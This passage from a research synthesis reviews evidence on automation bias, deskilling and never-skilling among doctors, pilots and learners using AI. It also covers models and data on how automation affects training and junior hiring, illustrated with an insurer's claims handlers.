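There is only weak evidence for many designers' hope that people will catch more errors if the AI explains itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were very imprecise. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the system reached it.

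Wrong advice still misled doctors in the Pakistani trial, even though all of them had taken the training course. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

People could also decide before they see the AI's answer. Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received AI advice as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. Using AI as a second opinion may still be better for other reasons, such as keeping doctors practised at diagnosis.

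Changing the rewards had a larger effect on behaviour. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned the same for any correct answer. A second earned less for accepting a correct AI answer but got a bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves. A third got a larger bonus for this, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

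| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus worked best on images that people tend to classify better than the AI, where it raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent. All participants could see the AI's confidence, so displaying it was not enough to produce this improvement.

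People often chose to work independently and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. The bonus on every image encouraged this, and some said they did it for the money. An insurer that paid handlers to write their own decisions might likewise receive reworded AI drafts.

Both bonuses also made people reject the AI more often on images where it was better than they were. A scheme that corrects overreliance on AI can therefore make people rely on it too little, although accuracy on those images still rose in this experiment.

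### When the employer sets the pace

The targeted bonus increased participants' mental effort and slowed them down. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 15.4 correct and 8.2 wrong answers per person in five minutes with the bonus, compared with 16.3 correct and 9.1 wrong without it. The firm would lose about as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, so the slower scheme would pay off only if a wrong answer cost the firm at least about as much as a right one earned. An insurer that bears little of the harm from a wrong refusal could reasonably choose the faster scheme.

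In a study by Goh and colleagues, doctors spent an average of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, but the difference was not significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a later randomised trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. If an employer has already counted on AI to save time, its staff may not get the extra time they need.

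Wrong advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The handlers with a hundred drafts a day have less than five minutes for each. In Huang and colleagues' model, a tight time limit can rule out both careful checking and doing the task by hand, so the worker has to rely on the AI whether she trusts it or not. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley meant by "abuse", and it would be unfair to blame the handler's psychology.

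However, none of these experiments compared a light workload with a heavy one, so they don't show how much commercial pressure adds to automation bias. The AI errors in them were also far more frequent than they would be in most offices. A handler who sees one wrong draft in a thousand has less reason to be suspicious than a radiologist who sees twelve errors in forty cases, so she might miss a larger share of the errors, though there would be far fewer of them.

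An employer can't tell whether handlers trust the system too much just by counting how often they change a draft. As Sánchez observes, people may almost never override a system because they accept everything uncritically, because the system is accurate, or because the workflow gives them no chance to disagree. If the insurer's handlers approve 99 per cent of drafts, its managers need to know how many of those drafts were wrong.

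## Losing skills and never acquiring them

A claims handler who has twelve minutes for each draft and doesn't particularly trust the AI might still approve a draft that wrongly refuses a claim, because she doesn't know how the flood exclusion works. She may have decided such claims herself once and forgotten how, which is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Or she may have joined the insurer after the AI arrived and only ever approved drafts. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because the AI does the work from which earlier handlers learned.

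The insurer can detect deskilling by comparing a handler's unaided work with her earlier work. A new handler has no earlier work to compare, so the insurer would have to compare her with people who learned the job without AI, and after some years it may not employ any. Never-skilling is probably also harder to repair. A rusty handler may need only a few weeks of practice, while a new one needs years of practice on the ordinary claims that the AI now settles.

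### When losing a skill does no harm

People often lose skills without harm. Few claims handlers could add up a long column of repair costs by hand as quickly as a clerk in 1950, and no claimant suffers for it. A reasonable test of whether a lost skill matters is whether anyone will need it to do the task, or judge the result, when the system fails. If a calculator breaks, the handler can use another, and she can also check one calculator against a second. But if the AI misreads the flood exclusion, somebody has to recognise the mistake and decide those claims properly.

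The insurer might need only two of its ten handlers to have the skill, provided the other eight know when to call them. How soon it would need the skill also matters. If the AI stopped working, the insurer could hold its letters for a few weeks while handlers relearned the job. But if the AI kept working and gave wrong answers, nobody would know that relearning was necessary unless someone still had the skill to notice the errors.

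### What pilots forget

Flying skills matter by this test because pilots have to take over when the automation fails. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (when the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away) with varying amounts of automation.

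The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. Only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, switched off. Yet they rarely strayed off course without them. During arrivals, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48 attempts by hand, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. That difference could be due to chance.

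The pilots had more trouble with partial automation than with none. In missed approaches, they strayed from their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but left the flight director and automatic throttle on, and in 2 of 32 when they did everything by hand.

The pilots' thinking skills had held up less well. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which they had all trained to do but no longer practised. Nearly all could tune in the right beacon, but they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 attempts, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Misses in the hand-flying tests during arrivals averaged less than 1,000 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. Overall, the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with keeping track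 of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments than with controlling the aircraft.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they keep actively supervising the automation.

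These results are more encouraging than Bainbridge's argument about physical skills, but less encouraging for offices, where the work is almost entirely remembering rules and recognising unusual cases. An older study cited by Casner and colleagues found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months.

Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reported that extensive use of automation causes pilots to lose these skills. The study by Casner and colleagues can't quite show that, because they tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Some of the 16 pilots may always have been poor at navigating by beacon.

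### Two colonoscopy studies

The best evidence on whether AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that across 44 randomised trials, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent for doctors working without it. But these trials don't show what happens to the doctors' own ability.

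Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on randomly chosen days. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations on days without AI in the three months after. The margin of error for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

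The comparison of patients seen before and after AI arrived at the clinics wasn't randomised, because the random choice of days determined only which patients got AI once the clinics had it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Their detection rate without AI was almost the same at the end as at the start. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what we would expect if using AI had no lasting effect.

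| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Found without AI, before its arrival | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Found with AI | 25.3% | 31.5% |
| Found without AI, later | 22.4%, while AI use continued on other days | 30.0%, after AI use had ended |

### Why the results might differ

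The Polish clinics changed in other ways besides adopting AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, soon after AI arrived, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients from the waiting lists may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long they took to withdraw the camera, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found.

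Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. The same increase here would have meant a rate of about 34 per cent. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less vigilant and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

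The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five women among the 19 doctors dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The men's rate fell by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Clinics that started with high rates had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back on their own.

Even if the effect was real, it is hard to believe that doctors with 28 years' experience forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in so short a period. They say this to rule out a change unrelated to AI, but it also counts against deskilling. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which would be a change in attention rather than the loss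 of a skill.

The timing of the two studies fits this explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The amount of exposure also fits. The Norwegian doctors performed an average of 134 examinations with AI, compared with about 39 in the Polish data (which exclude screening patients and the first 100 examinations at each clinic). If skills had declined through lack of practice, the Norwegian doctors would probably have lost more.

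The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss of skill because it counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports a Danish trial in which AI increased the number of 1–5 mm polyps that doctors found from 478 to 623, but made no significant difference to the number of larger ones. If doctors come to depend on AI mainly for finding tiny polyps, losing that skill would barely change the Norwegian count. The Polish figures are consistent with this, because doctors there found as many advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, per examination as before.

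Chance may also explain some of the difference. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a fall of between two and five points would be compatible with both studies. In a rough comparison, the difference between the two estimates is just short of statistical significance.

The result for the less experienced Norwegian doctors is even less certain. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. About 17 months had also passed by then, and doctors at that stage of their careers should be improving. Their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same at the end as at the start. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so we can't tell whether these doctors would have learned more without it. The study therefore provides some evidence against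 deskilling, but almost none about never-skilling.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who leave some of the searching to AI may put their attention to better use, for example by inspecting folds of the bowel that the camera tends to miss. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

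### What a decisive trial would need

Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. The Danish trial is a practical model. Its clinics alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without, so a change in the patients would have affected both conditions about equally.

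Alternating would not be enough to detect deskilling, though, because every doctor would still be exposed to AI. Some doctors would have to go without it for the whole trial. The researchers could then compare the unaided work of both groups before AI was introduced, while it was in use and several months after it was removed. A loss that appeared only while AI was in use would likely be due to reduced attention, whereas one that persisted after its removal would likely be due to lost skill. The trial should record polyps of every size and the time doctors spend looking for them, and it should analyse trainees separately.

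Such a study would also have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, it would need about 820 examinations in each group, or about 3,400 for a fall half that size. Even these numbers are too low, because the calculation assumes that examinations are independent, when each doctor performs many of them. With only 13 or 19 doctors, a few performing worse than usual for a few months can change the result.

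### Learning with the answers at hand

Experiments on learning are easier to run, because researchers can give AI to some beginners and then test everyone without it. In a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, software developers learned to use a new Python library (a collection of ready-made code) either with or without an AI assistant. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reports that those with AI were not significantly more productive, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test of whether they understood the concepts and could read and debug the code.

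Developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions, or adapted its suggestions by hand, learned about as much as they would have without it. Those who handed over the task learned less. The trial randomised access to AI but not how people used it, so the more curious developers might have learned more in any case.

A 2025 experiment with school pupils in Turkey addressed this problem by varying the AI. Hamsa Bastani, one of the professors behind the contracting paradox, and her colleagues gave some pupils an AI tutor that would supply answers and others one that gave only hints. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the answer-giving tutor did worse than those who had no AI tutor, while pupils who had used the hints-only tutor did not.

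*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They tended to improve less when the help had displaced their own reasoning. This is also weaker evidence than the Turkish experiment, because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

Together, these experiments suggest that learning depends mainly on whether the learner still does the thinking. An insurer could have new handlers decide each claim before they see the AI's draft. They would be slower, but they would get the practice, and comparing their decision with the draft would give them some feedback.

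### How help can lower effort and later skill

Aouad and colleagues give a formal account of how this could affect a whole workforce. A worker's total input *x* to a task is the sum of her skill *s*, her effort *e* and the AI's help *a*:

x = s + e + a

More input means more output, *p(x)*, but with diminishing returns. Each unit of effort costs her *γ*, so she chooses the effort that maximises

p(s + e + a) − γe.

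She keeps adding effort until the burden of one more unit would outweigh its benefit to her. The total input at this point is x*. Her effort is x* − s − a, or zero if her skill and the AI already provide at least x*. Each unit of help from the AI therefore replaces one unit of her effort, until she makes none.

At any given skill level, more AI never reduces output. But effort also builds skill. Aouad and colleagues model a worker's skill as moving up or down one step at a time, with probabilities that depend on her effort.

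Suppose x* is 10, and handlers are either novices with a skill of 4 or experts with a skill of 12. Each unit of effort gives a novice a 10 per cent chance of becoming an expert that year. Experts reach 10 without effort, but each year they have a 20 per cent chance of becoming novices again.

| Help from AI | Novice's effort | Share of experts in the long run | Average input when AI arrives | Average input in the long run |
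|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 75% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 13.75 | 13 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 16 | 10 |

The most helpful AI looks excellent at first because the office still has its experts. But novices no longer make any effort, so nobody replaces the experts who lose their expertise, and the office eventually produces less than it did without AI.

The moderately helpful AI raises output even in the long run, but the share of experts still falls from 75 to 60 per cent. An insurer that looked only at output would miss that fewer of its handlers could recognise a badly reasoned letter. A firm can therefore gain from AI while its capacity for oversight declines.

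Aouad and colleagues prove that the long-run loss of output can be very large, but it doesn't always occur. It depends on how strongly effort affects skill, compared with how strongly AI affects output. They assume that workers ignore how their effort now affects their skill later, and that AI substitutes for effort. But a worker who wanted a promotion might practise anyway. A hints-only tutor doesn't fit the second assumption well, since the pupil still has to work out the answer. This may be why the Turkish pupils who used one did not do worse in the exam.

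### Evidence that AI can teach

AI can also help people learn. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which it improved learning, particularly when it gave pupils personalised examples. They note that the benefit may be greatest where human teachers are scarce. The alternative to an AI tutor is often no tutor, as it is for many new employees whose senior colleagues are too busy to explain things.

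Medicine provides some evidence too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The boxes the AI draws around polyps may teach beginners what to look for. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so a single talented trainee could have produced much of the difference.

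Pedersen and colleagues had also expected less experienced doctors to learn from using the AI and to keep their improvement after it was gone. These doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations while using it, up from 31.9 per cent before. After adjustment for differences between patients, hardly any of the improvement lasted once the AI was gone. The AI seems to have helped these doctors find polyps without improving their own skill.

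Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. But doctors could have improved over three years for many reasons other than AI.

### From a short experiment to a career

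These experiments could exaggerate the danger, because most are short compared with the years it takes to become a good claims handler. A developer who learned less about a library on the first day may catch up the first time the AI fails and she has to fix the code herself. The experiments also test only the skill that AI took over. If AI lets a new handler spend her time on disputed claims instead of burst pipes, she may become better at the job overall, even though she would do worse on a test about burst pipes.

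They could also understate it. A beginner who skips the easy claims may not be ready to learn from the hard ones, in which case small losses would build up over the years.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the longest study of learning here, followed 10,419 people who practised from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI. For most users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower growth in skill. The exceptions were users who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those whose practice showed signs of a larger shift towards AI use tended to perform better than the others when working without AI.

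The paper suggests that elite programmers use AI to complement their practice, while others use it as a substitute. Qualifying for these contests requires real skill, so people who let AI do their practice for them tend not to get in. But these users chose for themselves whether to practise with AI, and some may have turned to it because their progress had already slowed. They were also practising to get better at programming, whereas a claims handler is mainly trying to finish her work.

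There is little data on whether the same thing is happening in ordinary jobs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that most measures of AI adoption record how people use the skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether they are learning new ones. The paper does not claim proof that AI erodes learning on a large scale. But an insurer whose experienced handlers learned the job before AI was introduced could report high output and few errors for years, even if none of its new handlers were learning to decide a claim.

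How much new handlers learn will also depend on whether firms keep hiring beginners and how much time they give them to learn. The developers who kept learning with AI did so by asking it questions and reworking its answers. A new handler with a hundred drafts to approve each day would rarely have time to do either.

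## Entry-level jobs, training and the labour-market evidence

The insurer could afford to train new claims handlers because somebody had to settle the easy claims, and beginners could do it. If AI settles those claims for almost nothing, a beginner will no longer do enough useful work to cover the cost of her training, even though the insurer will still need experienced handlers in ten years.

### Paying for lessons with work

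Suppose a trainee does claims work that would otherwise cost the insurer $50,000 a year, and her questions and mistakes take up $15,000 worth of a senior handler's time. The insurer breaks even if it pays her $35,000. She accepts less than her work is worth because she is learning skills that will raise her pay later.

Now suppose AI can settle the same claims for $5,000. Her work then saves the insurer only $5,000, and teaching her still costs $15,000, so she would have to pay $10,000 a year for the insurer to break even. That could still be a good deal for her, but few 22-year-olds have the money, and a bank is unlikely to lend it to her because it can't repossess what she has learned.

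The insurer could treat the loss as an investment and pay her anyway, but she might leave once trained, and a rival would then get the benefit. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites a field experiment by Amanda Pallais that found a similar problem with hiring. Giving an inexperienced worker a job shows other employers how good she is, so the firm that took the risk gains little from it. Firms therefore hire fewer beginners than would be best overall, with or without AI.

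### Who learns from whom

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds this bargain into a model of a whole economy. The model concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down and must learn by working with someone who has it.

Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert needs a fixed set of routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by novices. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices therefore accept lower wages to work for better experts, but wages can't fall below zero, so the very best experts have more willing novices than places. Ide compares these experts to elite consulting firms and banks, where juniors work extremely long hours for their pay, though he accepts that there are also other reasons these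 firms reject so many applicants.

A small example shows what automation does. Suppose there are six novices and six senior handlers, and the three best handlers have skill scores of 10, 8 and 6. Each team needs three novices, so the two best handlers take all six. The next generation has three people with a skill of 10 and three with a skill of 8, an average of 9.

If a machine replaces one novice in each team, the two best handlers need only four novices between them. The other two novices join the handler with a score of 6. Three teams now work instead of two, so output rises at once, and every novice still has a job. But the next generation's average skill is 8 instead of 9.

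In the full model, this effect compounds. Let n be the number of novices each working expert needs. There are as many experts as novices, so only the best 1/n of experts get a team. Ide assumes that the share of experts who are at least r times as skilled as the weakest one is r<sup>−1/θ</sup>, where a higher θ means more exceptional people. Setting this share equal to 1/n gives

r = n<sup>θ</sup>.

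The weakest expert with a team is therefore n<sup>θ</sup> times as skilled as the weakest expert overall. Her novices become the least skilled members of the next generation, so minimum skill rises by a factor of n<sup>θ</sup> each generation, and output grows at the same rate. Automation slows this growth by lowering n.

In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and machines are twice as productive as novices. When n falls from 1.7 to 1.2, growth falls from about 30 to 10 per cent per generation. The table compares output with what it would have been without the new automation.

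| Generations after automation | Difference in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | About zero |
| 4 | −16% |

If a generation lasts ten years, as the discount rate in the illustration suggests, the economy produces more for about three decades. Even so, the total value of present and future income falls by about a sixth, before counting the extra cost of machines. Ide proves that such a loss occurs only if future income counts for enough relative to today's.

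Experts automate even when it leaves them and novices worse off overall, because novices can't pay them not to. Suppose training with a top expert would add $60,000 to a novice's later earnings, while a machine would earn the expert $20,000 more than an unpaid novice would. The novice would be willing to pay more than $20,000 for the training, but she has only her labour to offer, and the machine has made that less valuable. The expert therefore buys the machine, leaving the two of them $40,000 worse off in total than if the novice had been trained.

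None of these numbers are estimates of the real economy. The permanent slowdown requires a steady supply of exceptional people to learn from. If they are too rare, growth eventually fades whether or not firms automate. In the basic model, novices inherit all of their mentor's skill, however many others she is teaching. Ide relaxes this assumption in an extension, where having fewer novices can help each one learn more.

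Some routine tasks teach nothing, so automating them doesn't harm learning. An insurer's trainees lose little if AI files the photographs, but more if it decides the claims they would have discussed with a senior handler. In the model, machines also make no mistakes, so a less skilled generation produces less but has no AI errors to miss. At a real insurer, less skilled staff might both produce less and let AI errors through.

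### When automation makes room for more trainees

Automation can also give beginners better teachers. If AI saves a senior handler enough time, she can run more teams and take on more trainees in total, even though each team needs fewer. Ide calls this the scale effect.

Suppose she has 30 hours a week for supervision and runs one team of three trainees, who need 10 hours each. AI then replaces one trainee per team and takes 5 hours a week to supervise. Each team now has two trainees and needs 25 hours of supervision, so she can run 1.2 teams with 2.4 trainees in total, still fewer than before. If the AI needed no supervision, she could run 1.5 teams and would be back to three trainees.

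So when supervision times add up, the scale effect can't be the larger one. For it to be larger, automating one task would also have to make the rest of the team's work quicker to supervise. If that brought the time per team down to 15 hours, she could run two teams with four trainees. This also means that checking the AI's drafts carefully leaves her less time to teach.

Technology that creates new tasks for novices has the opposite effect to automation. The best experts take on more novices, and growth rises even without a scale effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but he notes that it doesn't show where the affected beginners end up. The only evidence that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them is anecdotal.

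Better evidence that a first job matters comes from research unrelated to AI. Ide cites a 2006 study by Paul Oyer that found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, which had lasting effects on their research output.

### Trainees who leave and knowledge that nobody adds to

In Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo's 2025 model, one expert teaches one novice gradually, because the novice can't commit to staying once she has learned everything. According to Ide, AI that does the entry-level tasks shortens the period in which the expert can profit from the novice's work, but if AI also makes expertise more valuable, the novice has a stronger reason to stay and finish her training. For example, a trainee who expects to earn $150,000 as a senior handler will put up with low pay for longer than one who expects $90,000. Apprenticeships could therefore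 survive in professions where AI makes experts more productive.

A 2026 paper by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors shows, in Ide's summary, that AI agents can replace people's own effort to learn and so erode the stock of public knowledge. For example, if claims handlers stopped working out for themselves how courts interpret a flood exclusion, they would also stop writing the articles and notes from which handlers elsewhere learn. Each handler may lose little by skipping the effort and has no reason to consider what others lose. This could happen even if every beginner had a job and a good mentor.

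### Young workers in exposed occupations

These models predict changes that would take decades to show up in people's skills. Changes in hiring should show up much sooner.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI systems could do or speed up.

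Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth, so there was no sign of mass displacement.

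The gap among young workers came from firms hiring fewer of them. Young people in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose those jobs. Base pay hardly diverged either.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation use Anthropic's Claude. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but did not show the same decline where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is what we would expect if automation, rather than AI in general, were removing work that beginners do. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as correlations and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

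Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using American CVs and job adverts. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Ide reports that junior employment at adopting firms fell by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. The cause was again slower hiring. Counting adopters is closer to measuring actual use than counting exposed tasks. But firms choose to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

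In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys on AI use to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that they found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, though many Danish workers were using chatbots by then and had reorganised some of their tasks. Firms could still be hiring fewer beginners, so this result doesn't directly contradict the American ones. But it suggests that widespread use of AI need not quickly disrupt employment.

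### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler argue that researchers have blamed AI for labour-market effects of remote work. The two are easy to confuse because they affect many of the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and suitability for remote work, and electricians rank near the bottom. Across occupations, the correlation between the two measures is 0.77. The economist David Deming, in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, compares this to the correlation between the heights of parents and their children.

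Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. Beginners need supervision, which is harder at a distance, and they learn from colleagues nearby. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which sitting near colleagues increased the feedback software engineers received by 18.3 per cent. Even an insurer that doesn't use AI may therefore prefer to hire people who already know the job if its senior claims handlers work from home.

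Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with those one standard deviation below. When they considered AI alone, the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points more in the highly exposed occupations by 2025. The gap was about the same when they considered remote work alone. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that could be due to chance.

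The data can separate remote work from AI exposure because some jobs score high on only one of them. Lawyers can often work from home but have relatively low AI exposure, while receptionists have high AI exposure but usually have to work on site. According to Deming, junior hiring fell more in jobs that, like the lawyer's, can be done remotely but have low AI exposure.

Lambert and Schindler also found that firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms and regions that had not. This is stronger evidence than a rating of what work people could do from home.

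The entry-level job market also began to weaken before AI was widely used. Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. According to Employ America, only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, and recent graduates' job prospects had been getting worse for years by then.

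However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work in their own data, the gap shrank only slightly. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of new hires. They identified junior hires by age in payroll data, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role in online CVs and job adverts. Neither team has shown which of these differences matters.

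Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the decline is concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI. Remote work and AI could both be contributing, and firms that had already moved their work online may have found it easier to adopt AI.

The cause of the decline matters less for the supply of future overseers than for policy. If remote work caused it, AI's savings did not, and this part of the claim about commercial incentives fails. But the insurer still ends up with fewer trained people to check its AI.

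### Interest rates, education and the pandemic boom

American interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, which gave firms a reason to hire less. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation "flawed", and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite their work as a reason to consider interest rates instead. The table shows how much the gap in youth employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other explanations. It uses firms they could follow from 2018.

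| Allowing for | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | ±7 |
| Interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Education | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Interest rates make no difference here. However, the measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

Education matters much more. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. We can't tell from the data which of two possible explanations is right. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect.

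The pandemic hiring boom is a less convincing explanation for the whole decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They were back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years after that. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, which hired especially heavily in the boom.

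A bigger problem is that ADP's firms may not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. So the 19 per cent figure is probably a better guide for insurers than for hospitals. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say their within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices.

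### Relative gaps and real people

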